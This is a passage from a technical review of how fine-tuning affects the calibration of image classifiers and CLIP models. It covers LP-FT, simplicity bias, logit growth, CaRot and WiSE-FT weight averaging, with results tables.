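This may be partly luck. On familiar animals the fully fine-tuned model was right 95.2% of the time, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 4.8 points. Its RMS error was 11.3 points, so it was probably underconfident. If so, its accuracy moved closer to its confidence when it fell on unfamiliar animals. LP-FT's confidence was about right on familiar animals, so it was probably too high once accuracy fell by 14 points. RMS error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the published figures can't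 confirm this explanation.

The other two results depend on the details of training. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning was also the most accurate method out-of-distribution, so distortion did little visible harm there. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the task with a larger, differently pretrained network, the probe had an out-of-distribution error of 7.0 points, compared with 11.5 for full fine-tuning.

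On DomainNet, full fine-tuning reached only 76.1% accuracy even on familiar sketches, despite high training accuracy. Kumar and colleagues had got 84.5% on the same task. On the other kinds of picture, its accuracy was 45.2% and its calibration error was 44 points, which almost certainly means it was overconfident. Data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures) cut this error to 25.6 points, and cut LP-FT's from 19.8 to 14.0. Augmentation is therefore worth trying with either method, but the linear probe was still better calibrated.

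On DomainNet, full fine-tuning detected anomalies slightly better than the probe did, although its calibration was far worse. Detecting irrelevant pictures well is therefore weak evidence that a model is well calibrated on relevant ones.

### Reliance on simple features

Trivedi and colleagues propose simplicity bias as a second mechanism. Neural networks tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label, such as a texture or background, even when a more complex feature would be more reliable. They suspect that full fine-tuning on DomainNet led the model to rely on such features, which would explain why it did well on the training sketches and badly on new ones.

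To test this, they joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit. Each class had its own digit, such as 2 for birds, and the digit matched the class 95%, 99% or 100% of the time in the training data. The right label was always that of the picture, but the digit was much easier to recognize. They then tested the models on STL photographs with digits assigned at random, so a model relying on the digit would do badly.

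| Accuracy with random digits (%) | 95% match in training | 99% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.1 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2 | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| LP-FT | 84.2 | 78.1 | 75.5 |
| Training from scratch | 18.2 | 12.0 | 10.6 |

When the digits matched, the fully fine-tuned models scored about 98% or more on the same photographs. They had mostly learned to read the digit, even though they started from a network that could recognize the pictures. The probe and LP-FT relied on the digit much less. When 95% of the digits matched, some fine-tuning after the probe helped.

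The test measured accuracy rather than confidence, but a model that has learned to rely on the digit will likely give confident wrong answers when the digit is misleading. Measuring its calibration on data where the digit still matches would not reveal this problem.

Trivedi and colleagues then changed the probe stage of LP-FT in three ways:

- Virtual adversarial training penalizes the probe if a small change to the features changes its predictions.
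- Uncertainty-driven perturbation trains the probe on features shifted in the direction that makes it least certain.
- The "soup" trains several sparse probes, each using some of the features, and averages their weights.

In the digit test, all three methods raised accuracy with random digits by at least 2 points over ordinary LP-FT. The first two worked less well when applied only in the later fine-tuning stage, probably because the head already relied on the digit by then.

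On real data, the modified probes improved calibration unevenly. On CIFAR-10, they cut LP-FT's out-of-distribution error from 11.4 points to between 7.6 and 8.2, and raised its anomaly AUROC from 0.65 to between 0.83 and 0.96. On Living-17, they made almost no difference. On DomainNet, the soup lowered the error from 19.8 to 17.5 points, virtual adversarial training barely changed it, at 20.2, and uncertainty-driven perturbation raised it to 24.8.

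The features moved about as far as in ordinary LP-FT, so less distortion can't explain the gain on CIFAR-10. The gain might come from less reliance on simple features. It might also have a more direct cause, since a probe trained to tolerate changes in its input may give less extreme probabilities. Without any fine-tuning afterwards, the modified probes had CIFAR-10 errors of 6.3 to 7.2 points, compared with 13.0 for the ordinary probe.

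### How confidence rises without new answers

A model can also become overconfident without any harm to its features. Doubling every logit, the reverse of temperature scaling, leaves the answers unchanged but makes the probabilities more extreme. With two classes whose logits differ by a margin *m*, the confidence is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*m*)), so doubling the margin from 2 to 4 raises confidence from 88% to 98%. If the model is right 80% of the time, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 8 points to 18.

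Cross-entropy rewards this growth, as Guo and colleagues pointed out. On a training example that the model already gets right, the loss is log(1 + *e*^(−*m*)), which keeps falling as the margin increases and never reaches zero. Suppose a model gets all its training examples right but only 80% of its test inputs, always with the same margin:

| Margin | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
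| 1.39 | 80.0% | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.527 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.818 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 1.600 |

The test loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, where confidence equals accuracy, but the training loss keeps falling as the margin grows. If the model also got 20% of its training examples wrong, the training loss would be lowest at 1.39 too, and the margin would stop growing there. Logit growth is therefore mainly a danger when a model can fit its training set almost perfectly. Temperature scaling completely reverses the growth in this example, since dividing a margin of 4 by 2.89 gives 1.39 again.

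*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) tracked adapted CLIP models epoch by epoch. Accuracy rose quickly at first while the logits stayed close to the original model's. Later training changed confidence more than it improved accuracy, as expected if the logits were growing, although some models became underconfident. *Confident in a Confidence Score* found a related but worse pattern in fine-tuned language models. The probability of many outputs kept rising with each epoch while their quality often fell. Logit growth alone can't explain the fall in quality, because it leaves the answers unchanged.

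### The probe stage enlarges the head

Tomihari and Sato (2024) found in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* that LP-FT can limit feature distortion and encourage overconfidence for the same reason. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on text classification tasks and measured the norm of the head, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the norm was about 0.8 after full fine-tuning. With LP-FT, the probe stage raised the norm to 28.6, where it remained after fine-tuning.

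Full fine-tuning can change the features until the training examples are easy to separate. The gradient then almost vanishes before the head's weights have grown much. A probe can train only the head. RoBERTa's original features also point in nearly the same direction for all inputs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 on RTE, so the probe probably needs large weights to turn small differences between features into clear decisions.

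A large head limits how far the features move in the second stage. If a logit is the product of one head weight and one feature, and training has to raise the logit by 2, the feature must rise by 2 when the weight is 1 but only by 0.1 when the weight is 20. Tomihari and Sato derive a general version of this result from the neural tangent kernel, which approximates training as a linear process near its starting point. In one step of training, the change in the features is proportional to the head's size, and the resulting change in the logits is proportional to the square of that size.

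Their measurements are consistent with this. On RTE, features moved a distance of 21.2 in full fine-tuning and 3.3 in LP-FT. When the researchers rescaled the head before fine-tuning, features almost always moved less with larger heads. But the benefit for accuracy was small. After training on Amazon reviews, LP-FT averaged 57.1% accuracy on three other sentiment datasets, compared with 56.4% for full fine-tuning.

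The large head can also produce extreme logits. LP-FT had a higher ECE than full fine-tuning on six of eight datasets, but the average rose only from 14.1% to 15.3%. The biggest increase was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where ECE rose from 13.6% to 18.9%. Adding a probe stage before LoRA raised ECE on all eight datasets, and the average rose from 10.7% to 13.7%, though plain LoRA seems to have learned nothing on two of them.

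On most of these datasets the head was more than ten times larger after LP-FT, so an average increase of about one point is modest. Confidence depends on the head multiplied by the differences between features, and LP-FT leaves those differences small. Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE to 6.5% for LP-FT and 6.2% for full fine-tuning. These tests used in-distribution data, where temperature scaling works best.

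### Where the mechanisms disagree

| Mechanism | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Can one temperature repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distortion | Little harm, because the head suits the changed features | Lower accuracy, with confidence too high or too low | No, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs need different corrections |
| Reliance on simple features | Good calibration while the simple feature predicts the label | Confident errors when it misleads | No, for the same reason |
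| Logit growth | Overconfidence with unchanged accuracy | More overconfidence if accuracy is lower | Yes for familiar inputs, partly for unfamiliar ones |

Training the probe until its head fits the task as well as possible should limit distortion, and a large head helps, but stopping earlier or penalizing large weights should better limit logit growth. A reasonable compromise is to train the probe fully and fit a temperature at the end, because a temperature can correct for an oversized head but not for lost features.

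LP-FT had an RMS calibration error of only 2.2 points on familiar Living-17 animals, so its logits were not too large for those pictures. Its error rose to 12.6 points on unfamiliar animals, and the simplest explanation is that accuracy fell more than confidence did. That can happen even if the model's features are undamaged, and neither LP-FT nor a temperature fitted on familiar animals would prevent it.

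### Limits on logit size during training

If logit growth causes overconfidence, limiting the logits during training should help. Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues tested this in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) on CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt tuning freezes the whole model and replaces the words around the class name with trained vectors. Even this light training damaged calibration. With CoOp, a common prompt-tuning method, and 16 pictures per ImageNet class, the average ECE on four shifted versions of ImageNet rose from 7.2% to 11.0%.

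Murugesan and colleagues argue that what matters is the range of the logits, the largest minus the smallest, and not their norm, to which earlier work had attributed the miscalibration. Logits of 12 and 10 have a much larger norm than logits of 2 and 0 but give the same probabilities. In the adapted CLIP models, the norm had fallen while the range had grown. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the loss whenever a logit went outside the range that the original CLIP gave for the same image. This lowered CoOp's ECE from 11.0% to 8.1% and raised accuracy by one point.

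Rescaling each picture's logits after training to their range in the original model worked slightly better, with an ECE of 7.8%, and needed no labels. In this case, the original model's logits were as useful for fixing calibration after training as for protecting it during training. Too narrow a range can also hurt calibration, as rescaling to half the original range raised ECE to 24.4%.

A later test found a larger drawback. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, trained prompts on some of the classes in each of 11 datasets and tested them on both those classes and new ones. Prompt tuning tended to make CLIP underconfident on the trained classes and overconfident on the new ones. A limit on the logits can help with only the second problem:

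| Method with CoOp | ECE, trained classes (%) | ECE, new classes (%) | Accuracy, trained classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, no training | 3.6 | 4.4 | 69.5 |
| CoOp | 6.4 | 12.5 | 81.0 |
| CoOp with temperature scaling | 3.0 | 9.5 | 83.1 |
| CoOp with the range penalty | 9.3 | 5.2 | 77.7 |
| CoOp with Sharifdeen and colleagues' method | 2.9 | 4.8 | 82.6 |

Most of the accuracy lost with the penalty was on one dataset of satellite pictures, where accuracy fell from 90% to 47%. The original CLIP was right on only 57% of those pictures, so keeping the fine-tuned model's logits close to the original's probably stopped it from learning the task.

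*M-PFT* (Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues, 2026) traces both problems to the vectors that represent the classes. Prompt tuning can push these vectors together, which limits the gap between the top two logits and therefore the model's confidence. It can also move them from their original positions, which can inflate the margins between new classes. The first effect is less certain. With CLIP's usual scaling factor of 100, the derived limit on confidence between two classes is 85% if their vectors are one degree apart, but it hardly matters at ten degrees. *M-PFT* also found that this effect correlated only weakly with calibration error across datasets for the trained classes. If the second effect is real, feature drift and oversized logits are partly the same problem.

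Other ways of limiting confidence have had mixed results. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) limits a language model's confidence on easy maths problems so that repeated sampling works better. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) reports that label smoothing, which trains towards targets slightly below 100%, can preserve calibration in language models but is much less effective in some. The literature review in *h-calibration* (2025) cites many negative reports on such training methods and notes that they often reduce accuracy.

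Sharifdeen and colleagues avoided most of these problems by combining two terms. One rewards a large and consistent margin for the right class, which counters underconfidence on the trained classes. The other keeps the mean and spread of the class vectors close to the original CLIP's but lets individual vectors move. The method's ECE was only slightly lower than temperature scaling's on trained classes, but about half as large on new classes, where temperature scaling had no labeled examples to learn from.

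## CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet

CLIP can classify pictures without any training on the task, so researchers can measure its calibration on the same test before and after fine-tuning. This isn't possible with networks that first need a new head. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim et al., 2024) reports that standard fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1,000 classes tripled CLIP's ECE on five shifted test sets, while its accuracy there fell by less than a percentage point.

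### How CLIP matches pictures to text

CLIP has two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and a text encoder that turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Pretraining adjusts both encoders so that each picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from the vectors of other captions in the batch. This is called contrastive training.

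To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for every possible class, such as "a photo of a fox". The logit for a class is 100 times the cosine similarity between the picture's vector *v* and the caption's vector *t*:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(100\cos(v, t_c))}{\sum_k \exp(100\cos(v, t_k))}$$

Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to "fox", 0.28 to "wolf" and 0.25 to "bus". CLIP multiplies these by 100 to get logits of 30, 28 and 25, which give "fox" a confidence of 88%. If fine-tuning raises only the "fox" similarity, to 0.32, the confidence becomes 98%. Small movements of the vectors can therefore change confidence a great deal.

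Using CLIP this way is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labeled pictures from the task. The caption vectors serve as the head, so the user can change the classes by writing new captions.

### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

Oh and colleagues used OpenAI's CLIP with an image encoder called ViT-B/16. Their shifted test sets were ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions. They compared five training methods:

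- Standard fine-tuning trains the image encoder and a linear head with cross-entropy for ten epochs. The head starts from CLIP's caption vectors.
- LP-FT spends five epochs on the probe, starting from a random head, and five on full fine-tuning.
- FLYP ("fine-tune like you pretrain") keeps the contrastive loss and trains both encoders to match each picture to a caption naming its class.
- Lipsum-FT adds a penalty to cross-entropy that uses random text to preserve the relation between pictures and language.
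- CaRot, their own method, adds two terms to FLYP's loss.

| Method | Accuracy, ImageNet (%) | Accuracy, shifted (%) | ECE, ImageNet (%) | ECE, shifted (%) | ECE, shifted, after temperature scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 58.4 | 5.7 | 7.4 | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.5 | 57.5 | 8.8 | 21.9 | 12.6 |
| LP-FT | 82.5 | 59.9 | 5.1 | 14.7 | 9.8 |
| FLYP | 82.7 | 59.4 | 6.4 | 18.4 | 12.2 |
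| Lipsum-FT | 83.3 | 61.0 | 3.8 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 62.6 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 9.3 |

(The published zero-shot figures after temperature scaling repeat FLYP's, which is probably a copying error, so the table omits them.)

Standard fine-tuning barely changed accuracy on the shifted sets, so most of the extra calibration error probably came from higher confidence. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model was right 44% of the time and had an ECE of 30%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was 74%. Calibration on ImageNet itself was little help in predicting this problem, since LP-FT had a slightly lower ECE there than the original CLIP but twice the original's ECE on the shifted sets.

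A poor starting head can't explain the damage from standard fine-tuning, because the head began with caption vectors that already suited the features. LP-FT may have done better simply because it trained the image encoder for half as long.

Temperature scaling, fitted on ImageNet, removed over 40% of standard fine-tuning's calibration error on the shifted sets, leaving an ECE of 12.6%. Prevention worked better here. CaRot had an ECE of 7.9% without any repair, and its accuracy was also higher.

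The results on two other versions of CLIP are less favorable to LP-FT:

| Method | ResNet-50: accuracy, shifted (%) | ResNet-50: ECE, shifted (%) | ViT-L/14: accuracy, shifted (%) | ViT-L/14: ECE, shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 42.5 | 9.6 | 70.9 | 7.1 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 42.0 | 28.0 | 66.0 | 20.4 |
| LP-FT | 41.6 | 32.7 | 64.1 | 25.2 |
| FLYP | 42.7 | 21.3 | 71.4 | 14.7 |
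| CaRot | 42.7 | 17.1 | 74.1 | 7.4 |

LP-FT was worse calibrated than standard fine-tuning with ResNet-50, an older and smaller kind of image encoder. The same seems to hold for the large ViT-L/14, but that result is uncertain because the paper's appendix swaps the figures for the two methods. The oversized head that Tomihari and Sato found after the probe stage may be one reason for LP-FT's worse calibration.

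CaRot almost matched the original CLIP's calibration on the larger encoder but not on ResNet-50, where its ECE was nearly twice the original's. (The appendix figures for the five test sets average 21.1% rather than 17.1%, apparently because one entry is a duplicate. If 21.1% is right, CaRot was hardly better than FLYP.)

CaRot's advantage in accuracy extends to other tasks. *StarFT* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP models on ImageNet and then tested them zero-shot on four other datasets. CaRot averaged 86.5% accuracy, FLYP 85.0% and standard fine-tuning 83.1%.

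### The error bound behind CaRot

Oh and colleagues designed CaRot around a bound on out-of-distribution error that contains only quantities measurable on the training distribution, plus terms that training can't control. It concerns a yes-or-no question and a predictor *h* that outputs a probability. Let ε be the mean squared distance between the predictor's probabilities and those of an ideal calibrated predictor. With high probability,

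$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ood}}(h) \;\le\; \hat{\varepsilon}_{\mathrm{id}}(h) + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}(\tilde{\Sigma}_{\mathrm{id}})} + \Delta + \text{sampling error}$$

The first term on the right is the error on in-distribution data. In the second term, *d* is the number of features and σ_min is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix, after rescaling each feature to variance 1. Δ is the combined error of the best single predictor for both kinds of data. The sampling error shrinks as the training set grows. The right-hand side is also an upper bound on a combination of squared classification error and the sharpness of the predictions, so the researchers hoped to improve accuracy and calibration together.

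The second term measures redundancy among the features. Suppose the two features "has fur" and "has whiskers" have a correlation of 0.9. The singular values are then 1.9 and 0.1, and the term is 2/0.1 = 20. If the features were uncorrelated, the term would be 2. Redundancy is risky because a model can't learn from training which of two nearly identical features matters. It may rely on the wrong one and fail when the two no longer occur together in new data.

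The bound requires strong assumptions. The relation between inputs and labels and the distribution of each individual feature must stay the same, so only the relations between features can change. Every pair of features must be jointly Gaussian, and the predictor must be a sum of functions of single features. Replacing photographs with sketches almost certainly violates the assumption that each feature's distribution stays the same.

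A more basic problem is that the inequality holds for every model, however bad, so it guarantees nothing in practice. Every rescaled feature has variance 1, so the singular values average 1 and the smallest is at most 1. The second term is therefore at least *d*, which is 512 for ViT-B/16, while the error on the left can't exceed 1. The inequality can still help in choosing what to try, and CaRot's two added terms correspond to its first two terms.

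### The two added terms

To reduce redundancy, CaRot penalizes the last matrix *W* of the image encoder for departing from orthogonality:

$$L_{\mathrm{OC}} = \lVert W^\top W - I \rVert_F^2$$

The penalty is zero when the columns of *W* are perpendicular and have length 1, so it encourages the output features to carry different information. Penalizing a small singular value directly worked about as well, with an ECE of 7.7% on the shifted sets, but took much more computation.

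To improve in-distribution calibration, CaRot uses self-distillation. Training starts with two identical copies of CLIP, a student with weights θ and a teacher with weights ψ. The student learns by gradient descent. Every 500 steps, the teacher's weights move a little towards the student's:

$$\psi \leftarrow \alpha\psi + (1-\alpha)\theta$$

Early in training, α rises to 0.9, so each later update sets the teacher's weights to 90% of their old values plus 10% of the student's. This makes the teacher a moving average of the student's recent weights. After the 50 updates in a 25,000-step run, the original CLIP's weights make up less than 1% of the teacher.

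The teacher and student copies of CLIP each assign probabilities to all the captions in a batch for each picture, and to all the pictures for each caption. The added loss is the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. Suppose the picture shows a husky and the batch contains the captions "husky", "wolf" and "airplane". The label assigns 100% to "husky", but the teacher might assign 70%, 28% and 2%. With the published loss weights, and considering this picture alone, the total loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are one quarter label and three quarters teacher, which makes the student's target for "husky" 77.5%.

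A target below 100% counters logit growth because raising the student's confidence past the target no longer reduces the loss. But as the student becomes more confident, so does the teacher, and the target rises. This kind of self-distillation therefore only slows the growth of confidence, whereas a fixed teacher would stop it.

### Testing the theory by removing parts

Oh and colleagues trained 111 small networks on synthetic data, and both terms worked as the theory suggests. Networks with more redundant features and worse in-distribution calibration tended to do worse under shift. In the best runs, the orthogonality penalty cut out-of-distribution ECE from 24.8% to 17.8%, self-distillation cut it to 17.2%, and the two together cut it to 16.0%.

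With CLIP, the results were very different:

| Main loss | Added term | ECE, ImageNet (%) | ECE, shifted (%) | Accuracy, shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | 8.8 | 21.9 | 57.5 |
| Cross-entropy | Orthogonality | 8.7 | 20.5 | 59.1 |
| Cross-entropy | Self-distillation | 6.0 | 17.0 | 60.7 |
| Cross-entropy | Both | 6.3 | 17.6 | 60.1 |
| Contrastive | None | 6.4 | 18.4 | 59.4 |
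| Contrastive | Orthogonality | 6.5 | 18.0 | 59.5 |
| Contrastive | Self-distillation | 5.2 | 7.7 | 62.3 |
| Contrastive | Both (CaRot) | 4.7 | 7.9 | 62.6 |

Self-distillation accounts for essentially all of CaRot's gain in calibration over FLYP on the shifted sets. Adding the orthogonality penalty to self-distillation made ECE on those sets slightly worse with either main loss, even though the penalty increased the small singular values as intended and so improved the quantity in the bound. This is good evidence that redundancy among features was not what limited calibration under shift.

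The gain also depends on the main loss. Self-distillation lowered ECE on the shifted sets by nearly 11 points with the contrastive loss but by only 5 with cross-entropy. It isn't clear why. Ordinary classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, so adding self-distillation to one will probably give the smaller gain.

In-distribution calibration, the bound's first term, doesn't explain the results well either. When combined with the contrastive loss and the orthogonality penalty, label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, had nearly the same ECE on ImageNet as self-distillation (4.8% and 4.7%). On the shifted sets, however, label smoothing had an ECE of 12.6%, compared with 7.9% for self-distillation. Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to the teacher's softer targets for harder pictures, which make the target for a husky among wolves less certain than the target for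 a husky among airplanes.

Some of CaRot's advantage, though, probably comes from lower confidence on everything. Increasing the weight on self-distillation had these effects on ECE:

| Weight on self-distillation | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Average of the five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 18.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 16.4 | 10.0 |
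| 1.5 (CaRot) | 4.7 | 5.8 | 12.4 | 7.9 |
| 2.0 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 10.3 | 7.8 |

On ImageNet and ImageNet-R, the calibration error fell and then rose, as it would if the model went from overconfident to underconfident. On ImageNet-A, where accuracy is much lower, the error kept falling. At the published setting, CaRot was probably a little underconfident on ImageNet. That would explain why temperature scaling improved its ECE on ImageNet from 4.7% to 4.0% but worsened it on the shifted sets from 7.9% to 9.3%. The fitted temperature would have raised confidence on all images, including those where confidence was already too high.

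Temperature scaling cut CaRot's lead over LP-FT on the shifted sets from almost 7 points to half a point, though CaRot was still about 3 points better than standard fine-tuning. So self-distillation does seem to improve how confidence varies between familiar and unfamiliar pictures, but by less than the headline figures suggest. The researchers chose a weight of 1.5 using the smallest singular value. Choosing it by ECE on ImageNet would have given a weight of 1.0 and an ECE of 10.0% on the shifted sets.

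### Was CLIP well calibrated to begin with?

OpenAI's CLIP models are fairly well calibrated, but others are not. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) tested 84 zero-shot CLIP models on ImageNet and several shifted versions of it. With the ViT-B/16 encoder, OpenAI's model had an average ECE of about 6%, compared with 13% for models pretrained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For ViT-L/14, ECE ranged from 3% to 17% depending on the pretraining data. Models trained on the smallest LAION subset (80 million images) were much worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

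Most of this variation was in the overall level of confidence. After temperature scaling on ImageNet, ECE fell to 5% for the two LAION models with ViT-B/16 and to 3–6% for all the ViT-L/14 models. The same temperature also improved calibration on shifted images. At similar accuracy, the rescaled zero-shot models were better calibrated than other models, including fine-tuned CLIP. A pretrained CLIP model's calibration can therefore be worth preserving even if it is poor before scaling, because one temperature works for both familiar and unfamiliar images. The 12.6% ECE that remained after temperature scaling suggests that standard fine-tuning weakens this property.

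The study's two versions disagree about how fine-tuning affects calibration. The earlier one, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, states that fine-tuned models tend to have "higher classification accuracy and lower calibration error", while the extended version reports increased calibration error on every test set. Both rely on a scatter plot without printed values, so readers can't resolve the disagreement directly from the figures. However, "lower" is almost certainly a mistake, because the earlier version also calls the result a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, which makes sense only if calibration got worse. In line with the extended version, Oh and colleagues found that standard fine-tuning raised ECE for all three encoders, both on ImageNet and under distribution shift.

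Tu and colleagues also compared fine-tuning methods, and their results partly match those above. FLYP increased calibration error, and its models stayed overconfident after temperature scaling. LP-FT and weight interpolation increased calibration error slightly, and temperature scaling corrected the increase.

Their results also bear on simplicity bias. They showed models pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. The share of correct answers based on shape was 47% for the original ViT-B/16, 35% after standard fine-tuning and 45% after contrastive fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning made the model rely more on texture. Contrastive fine-tuning largely avoided this but still damaged calibration, so greater reliance on texture can't fully explain the damage.

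### Prompt tuning and classes absent from training

Prompt tuning usually does less damage than standard fine-tuning, but it also puts the learned vectors into the captions of classes absent from training. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found underconfidence on the trained classes and overconfidence on new ones, a pattern that Sharifdeen and colleagues later reported too.

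Temperature scaling can make the second problem worse. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on some of ImageNet's classes, its ECE was 4.8% on those classes and 1.6% on the rest. Fitting a temperature on the trained classes reduced their ECE to 1.9% but raised it to 3.9% on the rest. As with CaRot, correcting underconfidence on familiar inputs probably made the model too confident on unfamiliar ones.

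Wang and colleagues' repair lowers confidence more for classes whose caption vectors have moved further from those of the trained classes. It needs only the class names. For CoOp, it reduced ECE on new classes by an average of 6.8 points. But *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* reports that the same repair raised ECE for four of five later tuning methods, most of which had much lower ECE than CoOp before the repair.

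Preventing the drift during training is more reliable. Ahamed and colleagues tested two penalties with MaPLe, a method that tunes the inputs to both encoders. One penalty pushes the class vectors apart, and the other keeps each one close to its position in the original CLIP.

| Loss with MaPLe | ECE, trained classes (%) | ECE, new classes (%) | Accuracy, new classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 3.3 | 6.2 | 75.6 |
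| With separation | 2.5 | 6.8 | 72.1 |
| With anchoring | 3.3 | 4.3 | 75.4 |
| With both | 2.8 | 4.1 | 76.1 |

Anchoring provided nearly all the benefit for new classes and barely reduced accuracy, while separation alone worsened both calibration and accuracy on those classes. With CoOp, the two penalties together cut ECE on new classes from 12.6% to 4.8%, close to the original CLIP's level. The penalties help less when a method is already well calibrated. With MMRL, a recent example, ECE fell only from 3.7% to 3.5%.

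Even tuning without labels can damage calibration. Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the prompt separately for each unlabeled test image, usually by making the model's predictions more certain. *D-TPT* (2025) found that the basic method raised accuracy on eleven datasets but worsened calibration. Adding a penalty designed to protect calibration gave a ViT-B/16 model that, under shift, had 0.7 points higher accuracy and 1.1 points lower ECE than the original CLIP. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) describes a correction that moves the adapted model's average uncertainty back towards the original CLIP's. On four shifted versions of ImageNet, this correction gave the lowest average ECE for each test-time method evaluated.

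## Averaging the weights of the original and the fine-tuned model

Unlike CaRot and the logit penalties, which change how a model trains, weight interpolation happens after training. A developer fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way, then averages its weights with those of the original. The method therefore repairs damage to the uncertainty estimates rather than preventing it. It needs no further training and, unlike temperature scaling, can change the model's answers.

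### WiSE-FT on CLIP

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, applied the idea to CLIP under the name WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the averaged model has the weights

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. Averaging produces a single network that runs as fast as the original or the fine-tuned model. The original model must already be able to do the task, as CLIP can with its caption vectors. If the network needed a new, randomly initialized head, that layer has no useful original weights θ₀ to average.

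The researchers fine-tuned several models of this kind on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet and the five shifted sets that Oh and colleagues later used. ALIGN and BASIC-L are image-text models similar to CLIP.

| Model | Version | Accuracy, ImageNet (%) | Accuracy, shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Original | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| | Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 53.8 |
| | Averaged, α = 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
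| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Original | 76.6 | 73.3 |
| | Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| | Averaged, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| ALIGN | Original | 76.4 | 74.6 |
| | Fine-tuned | 88.2 | 75.0 |
| | Averaged, α = 0.5 | 86.3 | 78.4 |
| BASIC-L | Original | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| | Fine-tuned | 87.5 | 76.3 |
| | Averaged, α = 0.5 | 87.9 | 83.4 |

Both averaged CLIP models were more accurate than their original and fine-tuned versions, on ImageNet and on the shifted data. But averaging lowered ALIGN's ImageNet accuracy by almost 2 points, and the averaged BASIC-L was slightly less accurate on the shifted data than the original.

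The best α depends on the test data. For ViT-B/16, accuracy on ImageNet peaked at 82.6% with α around 0.7, and accuracy on the shifted sets peaked at 63.5% with α = 0.4. Setting α to 0.5 came within one percentage point of both peaks, and Wortsman and colleagues recommend it when nothing is known about the data the model will face. Averaging can help even when the original model is poor at the task. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, the original CLIP had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts rare and common species equally) of 15.5 and the fine-tuned model 39.9, but the model with averaged weights scored 46.1.

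Averaging gave a better combination of ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift than lower learning rates, fewer epochs, early stopping or a penalty on distance from the original weights. These gentler training methods are also difficult to tune, because the damage elsewhere is hard to detect from ImageNet accuracy. With two learning rates that differed tenfold, ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points and accuracy under shift by as much as 8 points.

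### When averaging weights works

Averaging the weights of two networks usually produces a network that performs badly. For example, a network that multiplies its input by *b* and then by *v* returns the input unchanged when (*b*, *v*) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The average of those settings is (0, 0), which returns zero for every input. Large networks trained separately from random starting points have a similar problem, and their average is no more accurate than guessing.

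Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so the two models are usually much closer together. Suppose fine-tuning moves the tiny network's weights from (1, 1) to (1.2, 1.2). For an input of 1, the original network outputs 1 and the fine-tuned one outputs 1.44, which average 1.22. Averaging the weights instead gives a network with weights (1.1, 1.1), which outputs 1.21.

What matters is that the loss stays low along the straight line between the two sets of weights, a property called linear mode connectivity. Wortsman and colleagues tested it in terms of accuracy:

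$$\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_\alpha) \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_0) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_1)$$

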